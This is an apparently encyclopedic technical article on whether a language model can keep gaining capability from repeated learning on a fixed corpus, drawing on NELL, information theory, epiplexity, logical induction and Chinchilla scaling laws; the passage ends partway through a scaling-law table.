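# Limits of capability gains from continued learning on a fixed body of text

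## The claim and the background it needs

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. In the process, it picks up much of what people have written down, including facts, grammar, styles of argument and ways of writing software. Engineers train it on a very large collection of text, often a sizeable part of the public web. A *fixed corpus* is a body of text, such as an encyclopedia or one copy of the web, to which nobody adds anything new from the world during learning. The question is whether a system that keeps learning from a fixed corpus could keep gaining abilities without limit.

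The case for "yes" starts from a familiar experience. A student who goes back to a hard textbook after a year of study gets more out of it than on the first attempt. If a machine did the same, each reading would improve its understanding, the better understanding would improve the next reading, and nothing obvious would stop the process. The argument needs four premises:

1. The text contains enough. However much the system has extracted, something useful remains, either stated outright or implied.
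2. The system can combine what it reads in different places and reach conclusions that no single author wrote down.
3. Better understanding makes the next reading more productive.
4. Errors, whether they come from the text or from the system's own misreadings, do not accumulate.

If any one of them fails, the process stalls, or goes wrong.

### Arguments over unlimited self-improvement

A related but broader claim dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes the passage and works out the kinds of growth it could imply. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar forecast in 2008, which *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* cites as a leading statement of the view.

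Good's argument allows the machine to run experiments or collect data as it goes, whereas the rereading machine has only its corpus. Evidence for self-improvement in Good's sense would therefore not settle the narrower claim. Even the broad version is unsettled. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists a shortage of data among several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, and does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will prevail, because the more computers and AI agents a developer puts on a problem, the more of their work is repeated or lost.

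In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the most direct treatment of learning without limit, John Storrs Hall asks whether there is some level of learning ability above which a program can improve itself indefinitely. He calls that level "universality". One objection to the idea is what the field had come to call the bootstrap fallacy, a dictum based on decades of programs that learned for a while and then stopped improving. The best known were AM and Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's programs for inventing new concepts and rules of thumb. A second, theoretical objection is that every learner needs some built-in assumptions about what patterns to expect, and stronger assumptions make it learn faster but narrow the range of things it can learn.

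Against this, Hall offers a theoretical result and an example. Solomonoff's method of inductive inference provably finds any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but there is no known barrier to ever better approximations. Hall finds the example of the scientific community most persuasive. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but the community keeps replacing them and shows no upper bound on what it can learn. Hall concludes that universality is possible.

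That conclusion supports the rereading claim less than it seems to. Scientists learn from observation and experiment as well as from reading, so unbounded scientific progress would not be an example of unbounded learning from text. Solomonoff's result concerns the regularities in a given string, and once a method has found all of them, there are no more to find.

Critics of unlimited self-improvement argue that reasoning rearranges what one already knows, and that new knowledge has to come from the world. If thinking were enough, they say, science would not need laboratories. The worry is old. Mitchell recounts in *Machine Learning* (2026), a lecture on the history of the field, that Francis Bacon urged investigators around 1600 to collect data that could prove their hypotheses wrong, and that David Hume argued in the following century that examples alone never justify a general rule without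 some further assumption. In its bluntest form the objection is too strong, because a mathematician who derives a theorem from known axioms learns something without making any observations. Much of the dispute is about how far that kind of gain extends.

### How a language model learns from text

A model reads text as *tokens*, short units that average about three quarters of an English word. In *pretraining*, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model predicts each token in the corpus from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The text itself provides the correct answers, so no one has to label it. The resulting model is called a *base model*.

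The measure of success is the *loss*, which is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. For example, if each word in "Glass breaks when dropped" is one token and the model gave the words probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.25 in turn, the negative logarithms are 4.61, 3.00, 1.61 and 1.39. Their average, 2.65, is the loss. This means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among about 14 equally likely words.

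One full pass over the corpus is an *epoch*. Suppose the model trains on this sentence for many epochs, until it gives every word in it a probability of 0.9. Its loss on the sentence falls to 0.11. Suppose also that the probability it gives "shatters" after "Glass" falls from 0.03 to 0.001. When "Glass shatters" appears in a text the model has never seen, its loss on "shatters" is now 6.9, up from 3.5. This is *overfitting*, where a model learns peculiarities of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Researchers detect it by measuring loss on *held-out text*, which they keep out of training. A falling loss on the training text alone is weak evidence of improvement, since a model that had only memorised the corpus would score almost perfectly.

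Loss also differs from *capability*, which is what a system can do on tasks. The two usually improve together, which is why people want a lower loss.

After pretraining, developers often use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, something scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A precursor is the checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. It learned to judge board positions by playing against itself, and according to Mitchell it took eight to ten hours to become good enough to beat Samuel. It scored positions using a weighted sum of features that Samuel had chosen, such as the number of pieces on each side, and used those scores to look ahead for a good move. Because the rules of checkers determine the position that follows each move, the program could generate as many practice games as it had time for.

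### A toy model of repeated reading

Simple arithmetic shows what "without limit" would require. Suppose the first pass over a corpus brings a gain *g*, measured in any unit of ability.

If the first pass gains *g* and each later pass gains a fixed fraction *r* of what the pass before it gained, the total gain over unlimited passes is *S* = *g* + *gr* + *gr*² + ⋯. Multiplying every term by *r* gives the same series without its first term, so *S* − *rS* = *g*, and *S* = *g*/(1 − *r*). With *g* = 10 and *r* = 0.8, the total gain never exceeds 50, however many passes are made.

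Now suppose that pass number *k* gains *g*/*k*, so the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. These gains also shrink towards zero, but their total has no bound. The third and fourth gains together exceed *g*/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and each later group twice as long as the one before.

| Passes | Total if each pass gains 0.8 of the last | Total if pass *k* gains 10/*k* |
|---|---|---|
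| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 44.6 | 29.3 |
| 83 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 74.9 |
| 12,367 | 50.0 | 100.0 |

Diminishing returns and a ceiling are therefore different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. People often confuse them. The economist Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib in November 2024, compared a language model to a reader who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks and then reads a hundred more. Sumner guessed that this reader would not know even twice as much economics. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied in the comments that returns in AI had diminished "right from the start" and progress had continued anyway, and that what matters is how fast they diminish and what else can make up for it. Both can be right, because Sumner's reader is learning much more slowly but has not reached a limit.

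Models of self-improvement over time behave in the same way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *A* is capability and the exponent *p* (the essay writes *r*) sets how strongly present capability feeds further progress. If *p* is −1, each advance makes the next one harder, but *A* still grows for ever, as the square root of time. A ceiling has to be added as an extra assumption. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, considers a case where the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. Growth is then only slightly faster than linear, so there is no explosion, but intelligence still has no upper bound.

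An unbounded total may still be worth little in practice. In the table, the *g*/*k* reader needs 83 passes to reach 50 and more than 12,000 further passes to reach 100.

The toy model also shows that the third premise is ambiguous. It could mean that a second reading gains more than it would have without the first, which is easy to believe but compatible with any value of *r*, including a small one. It could also mean that each pass gains at least as much as the last. Gains can grow without limit in this model only if the second meaning holds, and the example of the student with the textbook is no evidence for that. The unbounded series also can't describe reductions in loss, because loss cannot fall below zero, so any unlimited gains from rereading must be gains in capability.

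Errors can reverse the gains from rereading. If each pass of the *g*/*k* reader also does a constant half unit of damage, through misreadings that later passes build on, the total peaks at about 26, and no pass from the twentieth on brings a net gain. By pass 105 the reader is worse off than before the first pass.

### The Never-Ending Language Learner

A group at Carnegie Mellon University set out to build something very like the rereading machine. Their Never-Ending Language Learner, NELL, began reading the web on 12 January 2010, according to *Never Ending Language Learning*, a set of slides by its leader, Tom Mitchell. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) says that each day NELL was to extract facts from web text and learn to read better than the day before. The test of better reading was whether NELL could return to yesterday's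 text and extract more facts, more accurately.

NELL was a system for extracting facts from web text, not a language model. Its designers gave it 123 categories (such as cities, birds and companies) and 55 relations (such as which team plays which sport), each with 10 to 15 examples. Four components then proposed new facts. One searched two billion sentences from a stored crawl for revealing phrases such as "mayor of X", where X is probably a city. Another searched the live web for lists and tables containing known examples and proposed the other entries. A third classified names by their spelling, and the last inferred new relations from those already stored. A proposal became a "belief" if one component assigned it a confidence above 90% or several components proposed it independently, provided it did not contradict the beliefs already stored. For example, a thing could not be both a city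 and an athlete. NELL used each day's beliefs as training examples for the next day's reading.

NELL stored 242,453 beliefs in 67 days. Carlson and colleagues had people judge 100 beliefs from each third of the run. Precision, the share judged correct, fell from 90% to 71% to 57%, while the number of new beliefs per third barely dropped. Multiplying the two gives roughly 80,000 correct beliefs in the first third, 55,000 in the second and 43,000 in the last. The returns clearly diminished, but three data points cannot show whether a ceiling lay ahead.

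Part of the decline came from NELL learning the easy facts first, and the rest came from mistakes that led to more mistakes. For example, NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. From sentences about web browsers, it then learned that the phrase "X are enabled in" indicates baked goods, and so it made "persistent cookies" a candidate baked good. The spelling component gave the same classification because it had learned that names of baked goods often end in "cookies". The cross-check failed because both components were wrong for the same reason.

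Agreement is a good test only when errors are independent, and the NELL group later worked out what agreement can reveal in that case. If two yes-or-no classifiers err at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁*e*₂. Three classifiers give three such equations in three unknowns, so a system can calculate its own error rates without seeing any correct answers, provided that each classifier beats chance. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that, with a weaker assumption about independence, the estimates for 15 of NELL's categories came within 0.01 of the true accuracy on average. The paper still describes the general problem as open. A system without outside feedback can check whether its beliefs are consistent, but consistent beliefs may be false.

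In practice, people supplied much of the correction. They approved or rejected the inference rules from the start, and over the first 802 rounds of learning they marked 85,088 beliefs as wrong. Project members did most of this in the first two years, and visitors to NELL's website did most of it later. By October 2010, NELL had collected 390,000 facts with an estimated accuracy of 87%, according to the New York Times article *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself* (2010).

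Over the longer run NELL did learn to read better. *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (Mitchell, 2017), the final report to the project's funders, gives a rise in mean average precision from 0.30 to 0.55. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones. By July 2017 NELL held about 117 million beliefs, only some 3% of them with high confidence. The improvement did not come from a fixed corpus, since NELL had the human corrections, up to 100,000 Google searches a day and, in 2017, a second large crawl of the web.

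NELL ran out of new material when a subject was finite. It found most of the world's countries in its first few hundred rounds but kept searching for more. After collecting "gladness" and "loneliness" as emotions, it went on to add "cavilingness" and "incredible lightness". Its knowledge base kept growing partly because its scheme gained new relations, many of which NELL proposed and people filtered. Mitchell and colleagues also warned that any part of a learner that cannot change, such as NELL's fixed procedure for finding noun phrases, may eventually limit the rest.

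By then the field was moving to neural networks that learn from raw text by predicting missing words or the next word, with no list of categories and no seed examples. The transformer, a network design published in 2017, made this work at very large scale, and GPT and its successors are based on it. What such a model learns is stored across billions of numbers, not in a list of beliefs that visitors to a website could delete one at a time.

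## What a fixed text determines, and what it costs to work it out

The first premise of the rereading argument is that there is always more to extract from a text. An encyclopedia contains the height of a mountain if it states it. In a weaker sense, it contains the answer to every multiplication problem if it explains how to multiply. Information theory strictly limits what a reader can learn about the world from a text, but not how long the reader can go on working out what the text implies.

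### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The *entropy* *H*(*W*) of an unknown quantity *W* is the average of log₂(1/*p*) over its possible values, where *p* is the probability of each value. Eight equally likely values give an entropy of 3 bits. The *mutual information* between *W* and a text *T* is the average amount by which reading the text reduces that uncertainty:

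*I*(*W*;*T*) = *H*(*W*) − *H*(*W*|*T*)

The bar means "given". If the text narrows eight equally likely values to two, it carries 2 bits about *W*.

Now let *W* stand for the facts about the world that one would like to know, *T* for a fixed corpus, and *M* for the model that training produces. Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the model's initial state, but these have no connection with *W*. The *data processing inequality* is then

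*I*(*W*;*M*) ≤ *I*(*W*;*T*)

In words, the model carries no more information about the world than the corpus did. The proof counts what the text and the model together reveal about the world, in two different orders:

*I*(*W*;*T*) + *I*(*W*;*M*|*T*) = *I*(*W*;*M*) + *I*(*W*;*T*|*M*)

The second term on the left is zero, because someone who already has the text learns nothing more about the world from a model made from that text and some unrelated random numbers. The last term on the right cannot be negative, because on average extra information never increases uncertainty. Dropping both terms leaves the inequality. The gap between its two sides equals the last term, which is the information about the world that was in the text but was lost in training.

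The result holds for any procedure, whether the system reads the corpus once or a million times, rewrites it, or debates it with copies of itself. It fails only if the system gets facts about the world from another source. NELL had several such sources, including human correctors and daily Google searches. An engineer who picks training settings by testing the model on fresh data also introduces outside information.

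Suppose a text gives the results of 1,000 tosses of a biased coin, of which 612 were heads. The best estimate of the coin's bias is 0.612, with a standard error of √(0.612 × 0.388 / 1,000), or about 0.015. Halving that error would take 4,000 tosses in total. Rereading the same 1,000 tosses does not reduce it. A reader who treats ten readings as 10,000 tosses will calculate a standard error of 0.005 and become more confident in the estimate, which is still 0.612 and no more accurate than before.

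We can also express the limit in bits. If every bias between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the 1,000 tosses provide roughly 4.4 bits of information about the bias, enough to pick out one of 21 equally likely values. Nearly everything else in the record is noise. Even someone who knew the bias exactly could not predict the next toss with certainty. Scaling laws for language models include a similar limit, called the irreducible loss.

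### Why the bound does not settle the question

A photocopy of the corpus meets the bound exactly, since it carries all the information about the world that the corpus does, but it has no abilities. The inequality is a poor guide to capability because Shannon's definitions do not account for the computation needed to work out what follows from a text.

A text that states the number 8,633 also determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, because no other primes multiply to give it. In Shannon's terms, a reader who has the number has no uncertainty left about its factors, but a reader who cannot factor still does not know them. A reader who can divide could find them by trying the primes in order, reaching 89 on the twenty-fourth try. A 600-digit number also determines its prime factors, but finding them this way could take longer than the age of the universe.

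Mathematics is the extreme case. The usual axioms of arithmetic fit on a page and imply infinitely many theorems. None of these adds any Shannon information to the axioms, so the inequality does not limit how many of them a reader can derive. The first premise is thus false for facts like the coin's bias but true for the consequences of a set of rules. Even an endless supply of consequences may be worth little, though, as with the sums 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 3 = 5 and so on.

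### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, redefined information to take account of what a reader is able to compute. They start with a *predictive family* 𝒱, the set of prediction methods available to the reader. Each method *f* takes some evidence *x* and returns a probability for every possible answer *y*. The family must also let the reader ignore the evidence. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average loss of the best method in the family:

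*H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y*|*X*) = the smallest average of −log *f*[*x*](*y*), over all *f* in 𝒱

The *𝒱-information* from *X* to *Y* is the improvement that the evidence brings:

*I*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*X*→*Y*) = *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y*|∅) − *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y*|*X*)

where ∅ means no evidence. If the family contains every possible method, these quantities reduce to Shannon's.

For example, suppose *X* is the product of two primes, and the smaller prime, *Y*, is equally likely to be any of the 24 primes up to 89. Without seeing the product, any reader has log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, of uncertainty about *Y*. A reader whose methods cannot use the product still has 4.6 bits of uncertainty after seeing it, so the 𝒱-information for that reader is zero. A reader who can find *Y* by trial division has no uncertainty left, so the 𝒱-information is 4.6 bits.

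Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted and decrypted versions have the same mutual information with an enemy's plans, but a reader with ordinary language skills learns almost nothing from the encrypted version and a good deal from the decrypted one. Decryption has therefore created usable information. Their measure is also asymmetric, unlike Shannon's mutual information. Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse, so the input can be very informative about the output while the output is nearly useless for finding the input.

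Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses 𝒱-information to test datasets, better describes it as processing that makes existing information easier to use without creating any. The inequality is a theorem about Shannon information, so it still holds even though 𝒱-information, a different quantity, doesn't obey it.

Adding methods to the family can only lower the reader's remaining uncertainty, and never below Shannon's value. That minimum is zero for the factors of 8,633 but well above zero for the coin's bias, however much the reader computes. More thought about any single question therefore helps only until the reader reaches that minimum, so unlimited gains from a fixed text would require an unlimited supply of questions.

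The experiments in the paper tested 𝒱-information as a statistical tool. It did better than approximations of Shannon information at finding which variables in a dataset depend on which, including genes that regulate one another, and at learning fair representations of data. None of the experiments had a system reread the same material.

### Epiplexity

𝒱-information concerns one chosen question. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask how much a learner with limited computing time can learn from a whole dataset. Their measure, *epiplexity*, separates patterns from noise.

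Imagine sending a dataset *X* to someone in as few bits as possible. The message has two parts. One is a program *P* that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, and the other is whatever further detail the recipient needs to pin down the actual data. A longer program can capture more patterns and so shorten the second part. Among all programs that run within a time limit *T* (here a number of steps, not a text), let *P*\* be the one that minimises the expected total

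|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and E is an average over the datasets that could have occurred. The epiplexity *S*<sub>*T*</sub>(*X*) is the length of *P*\*. The second term, evaluated at *P*\*, is the *time-bounded entropy* *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*X*), the part that looks random to this learner. For the 1,000 coin tosses, the program needs little more than the bias, and the tosses themselves take about 963 bits. The record is nearly all noise.

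The time limit makes a large difference. A pseudorandom number generator can stretch a secret seed of a few hundred bits into millions of digits. By Shannon's measure, the output contains only as much information as the seed. But to any learner with limited time and no seed, it is almost pure noise, with next to no epiplexity. (The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, which nobody has proved.) A deterministic calculation can thus create apparent randomness, and it can also create patterns worth learning.

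To show this, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule updates all the cells at once, setting each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The team started with random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They estimated epiplexity from the training runs. One simple estimate adds up the gap between the loss and its final value over the course of training, since a large, prolonged fall in loss suggests that the model has learned a lot.

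| Rule | What happened in training | Epiplexity | Apparent randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The loss did not improve | Low | High |
| 54 | The loss kept falling slowly with more computation | High | Medium |

The three rules are equally short and take the same computation to run. It therefore depends on the rule whether calculating from it produces anything worth learning, and more computation doesn't guarantee that it will.

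Another of their experiments shows both the limit on information and the computation required. The team ran rule 30 for only four steps on rows of 32 cells, hid the first *h* cells of the starting row, and had a model predict the outcome from the visible cells. Hiding *h* cells leaves 2<sup>*h*</sup> possible starting rows. The loss settled at *h* bits, which no method can beat because the missing cells are random. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with *h*, as one would expect if the model was in effect trying every possible starting row and discarding those that did not fit.

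Epiplexity can also fall as computing power grows. On rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly learned more and more about the small patterns that move across the row and collide. Models that worked through the intermediate rows did worse at first, but above a certain amount of computation they suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself repeatedly, which takes a very short program. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) similarly argues that a risk model can learn a lot from the price paths of simulated market crises, but that the epiplexity of those paths can collapse if the model also receives the simulator's code. The rule 54 result suggests that this happens only if the learner has enough time to run the code. Similarly, someone who knows the rules of chess but cannot search every game can still learn plenty from looking at games.

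The order of a text can also change what a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the text harder to predict and gave it higher epiplexity, perhaps because the model had to work out how the position could have arisen. After further training on two new tasks, models from both orders solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those from the harder order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

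For an unchanging dataset, however, the team derive a ceiling. Suppose a very large model's loss after *t* tokens is *E* + (*t*/*D*₀)<sup>−*β*</sup>, where *E* is the irreducible loss, and *D*₀ and *β* (between 0 and 1) are constants fitted to the data. Adding up the excess over the final loss across *D* tokens gives

*S* = *D*₀<sup>*β*</sup>*D*<sup>1−*β*</sup>/(1 − *β*) − *D*₀<sup>*β*</sup>*D*<sup>1−*β*</sup> = [*β*/(1 − *β*)] *D*₀<sup>*β*</sup>*D*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

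The learnable structure in a dataset of *D* tokens is finite, however much computation one spends. It grows with the amount of text, but more slowly than the text does. If *β* were 0.3, ten times as much text would contain about five times as much learnable structure. The limit exists because training on more than *D* tokens lengthens the program by more than it shortens the description of the data.

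That is the most direct theoretical case against unlimited gains from a fixed corpus, but it has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that the fitted curve holds at any scale, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that vastly more computation might reveal much simpler programs. Second, it counts only structure that helps to predict the dataset. A theorem that follows from a textbook's axioms but never helps to predict a sentence in the textbook adds nothing to *S*. They also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task, because the learned patterns may be irrelevant to it.

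### Improving beliefs by deduction alone

A mathematician can become more confident in a conjecture without making any observation or finding a proof. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this. If a statement φ is a theorem, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, so anyone who follows the rules of probability must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before seeing a proof.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) developed a theory of reasoners who do not yet know everything that their axioms imply. They contrast an unseen coin toss with whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. A reasoner can work out whether the digit is even by thinking alone, but not how the coin landed.

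In their model, a slow process proves a few more theorems from fixed axioms each day, while the reasoner assigns probabilities to all mathematical statements and revises them daily. The probabilities act as prices for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false, so at a probability of 50% the reasoner will buy or sell a share for 50 cents. *Traders* are strategies for buying and selling these shares, and the time a trader needs to choose its trades may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

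This forces the reasoner to learn. Suppose a program's outputs are always below 100, but the reasoner keeps pricing "output number *n* is below 100" at 50 cents. A trader who buys one share in each of these statements gains 50 cents per share, without limit. The reasoner can prevent this only by raising the price towards $1, and it must do so for later outputs before anyone has computed them. A logical inductor therefore learns the pattern before the individual statements are proved. Where no fast method can find a pattern, its prices approach the frequency with which the statements are true. For example, if late digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

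Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. Traders must respond smoothly to prices, so somewhere between a price at which a trader buys and a price at which it sells, it does neither. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. Its beliefs become fully consistent in the limit, but at every stage it still has more to learn.

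This result is the clearest theoretical support for the rereading claim, because it shows that a reasoner can keep improving forever without new observations. One limit on how well it applies to reading an encyclopedia is the amount of computation required. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", and its guarantees concern the very long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, so gains of this general kind are achievable in practice, though by other methods.

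The second is that the reasoner receives a steady supply of proved theorems against which to correct its prices. NELL had no such supply, and its mistakes led to more mistakes. Most sentences in an encyclopedia are also not axioms. If an entry gives the wrong year of birth, the person's age at death will be wrong even if it is deduced correctly.

### How far a small amount of evidence can go

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* makes the optimistic case. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have about 4.2 million bits. They work out that the bits form a picture, and over the following years they develop theories of the physics of the world in it. The moral is that human scientists fall far short of making full use of their evidence. According to the story, a machine that reasoned ideally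 would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third webcam frame of a falling apple.

Yudkowsky accepts that, on average, each additional bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But twenty well-chosen bits can single out one possibility in a million, and the basic laws of physics may be short enough to write down in a few thousand bits. By that standard, an encyclopedia contains far more evidence than its readers have ever used.

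Evidence can only separate hypotheses that predict different things, however. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For two hypotheses *A* and *B* and a text *T*,

P(*A*|*T*) / P(*B*|*T*) = [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] × [P(*T*|*A*) / P(*T*|*B*)]

If both hypotheses make the text equally likely, the last factor is 1, and reading the text does not change the odds. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. Suppose the only record of a village mill is a sentence saying that it burned down in 1742. Lightning and arson are both consistent with that sentence. A reader might know that lightning was the more common cause, but that knowledge comes from elsewhere, and studying the sentence more closely will not reveal which one burned the mill. Facts that nobody wrote down can be impossible to recover for the same reason.

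The falling-apple example has this problem too. titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, argues that the passage is wrong or at least misleading, and simple arithmetic supports this. Newton's gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple nears the ground. Over a one-metre fall, the increase shifts the apple's position by about one twenty-thousandth of a millimetre compared with a constant pull, while a webcam pixel covers perhaps a millimetre. So the frames can't be used to distinguish Newton's law from a constant pull, let alone from general relativity, whose corrections are smaller still. Yudkowsky claims only that relativity would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory, which is much weaker than claiming that it would be known to be right. These figures don't refute the weaker claim.

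The story illustrates the difference. Years of work by brilliant people narrow the theories of the message to two, and people then use new data to decide between them. One theory treats the picture as a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton. When the stars begin to flicker again, the first 128 bits of the new picture favour the five-dimensional theory. A later picture forces a major revision of the physics that people had built on it.

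Prediction has a related limit. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes an argument that more intelligence brings little benefit beyond a certain point, because small errors grow the further ahead one predicts. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about twenty days. A fixed text contains measurements of fixed precision, so no reader of that text can usefully forecast a system with this kind of error growth beyond a certain date.

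Sotala replies that such limits are real but that people may be a long way from them. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. Sotala also cites a comparison of professions in which weather forecasters and chess masters develop expertise, while stock brokers and parole officers do not. Weather forecasters and chess masters soon find out whether they were right. A reader of a fixed corpus can practice with that kind of feedback only on questions whose outcomes the corpus records.

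## Returns from adding more text

Researchers have measured the gains from fresh text, which a system with a fixed corpus lacks, more thoroughly than those from most other sources. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, show each model almost every passage only once, and fit a formula, called a *scaling law*, to the losses.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) presented the first widely used laws of this kind. It reported that loss fell as a power of the amount of text, as long as the model was large enough not to be the bottleneck. Under such a *power law*, multiplying the amount of text by some factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and restates the result in those terms, with the text required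 growing as the 11th power of accuracy. Halving the loss therefore takes 2¹¹, or about 2,000, times as much text.

Extended far enough, these simple power laws would bring the loss to zero, which is impossible for text whose next word is not fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues recognised that the trends would have to level off at some point.

Kaplan's team also advised developers to spend extra computation mainly on larger models. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, arguing that Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for training runs of every length. Training normally makes smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end, so the loss partway through a long run is higher than it would be in a run planned to end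 at that point. After correcting for this, Hoffmann's team found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the computation.

DeepMind tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion *parameters* (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as training its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

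### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however large *N* and *D* become. The second term is the added loss that arises because a finite model cannot represent every pattern in language. The last term is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text.

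That last term combines the effects of more information and more training, because when a model sees each passage once, adding text also adds rounds of adjustment. Hoffmann and colleagues' derivation attributes the term to both, so the law can't show how much of the benefit comes from the content of the extra text and how much from the extra training. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the law assumes every token is new, so it needs modification before it can describe repeated text.

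To find the constants, the DeepMind team used more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They chose the five values that brought the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses closest together, using an error measure that gives outlying runs little weight. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

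Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the forecasting group Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The original data were not public, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart. Their best fit had *E* = 1.82, *B* = 2,085 and *β* = 0.37, while *A* and *α* changed much less. The original fitting program had stopped too early because the DeepMind team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which one of the team's lead authors confirmed. The DeepMind paper also rounded *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

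There is a simple check on which constants are better. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations. For a fixed amount of computation, the formula gives the lowest loss when

*αA*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> = *βB*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

For Chinchilla, the original constants give 0.028 on the left side and 0.046 on the right, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that these constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20, the ratio that DeepMind's other two methods supported. With the refitted constants, both sides equal 0.028. The correction did not change the practical advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant whenever *α* and *β* are nearly equal, as they are in the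 refit.

The individual constants are less secure. The refitted *B* has a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value.

### What ten times as much text buys

With the original constants, the data term at one trillion tokens is 410.7/(10¹²)<sup>0.28</sup>, or about 0.18. A model with 70 billion parameters also has a model-size term of 0.08, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.18 = 1.95. The table extends the calculation to larger amounts of text.

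| Fresh tokens | Data term, original | Loss of a 70-billion-parameter model, original | Data term, refit | Loss of the same model, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.18 | 1.95 | 0.085 | 1.98 |
| 10 trillion | 0.09 | 1.87 | 0.037 | 1.94 |
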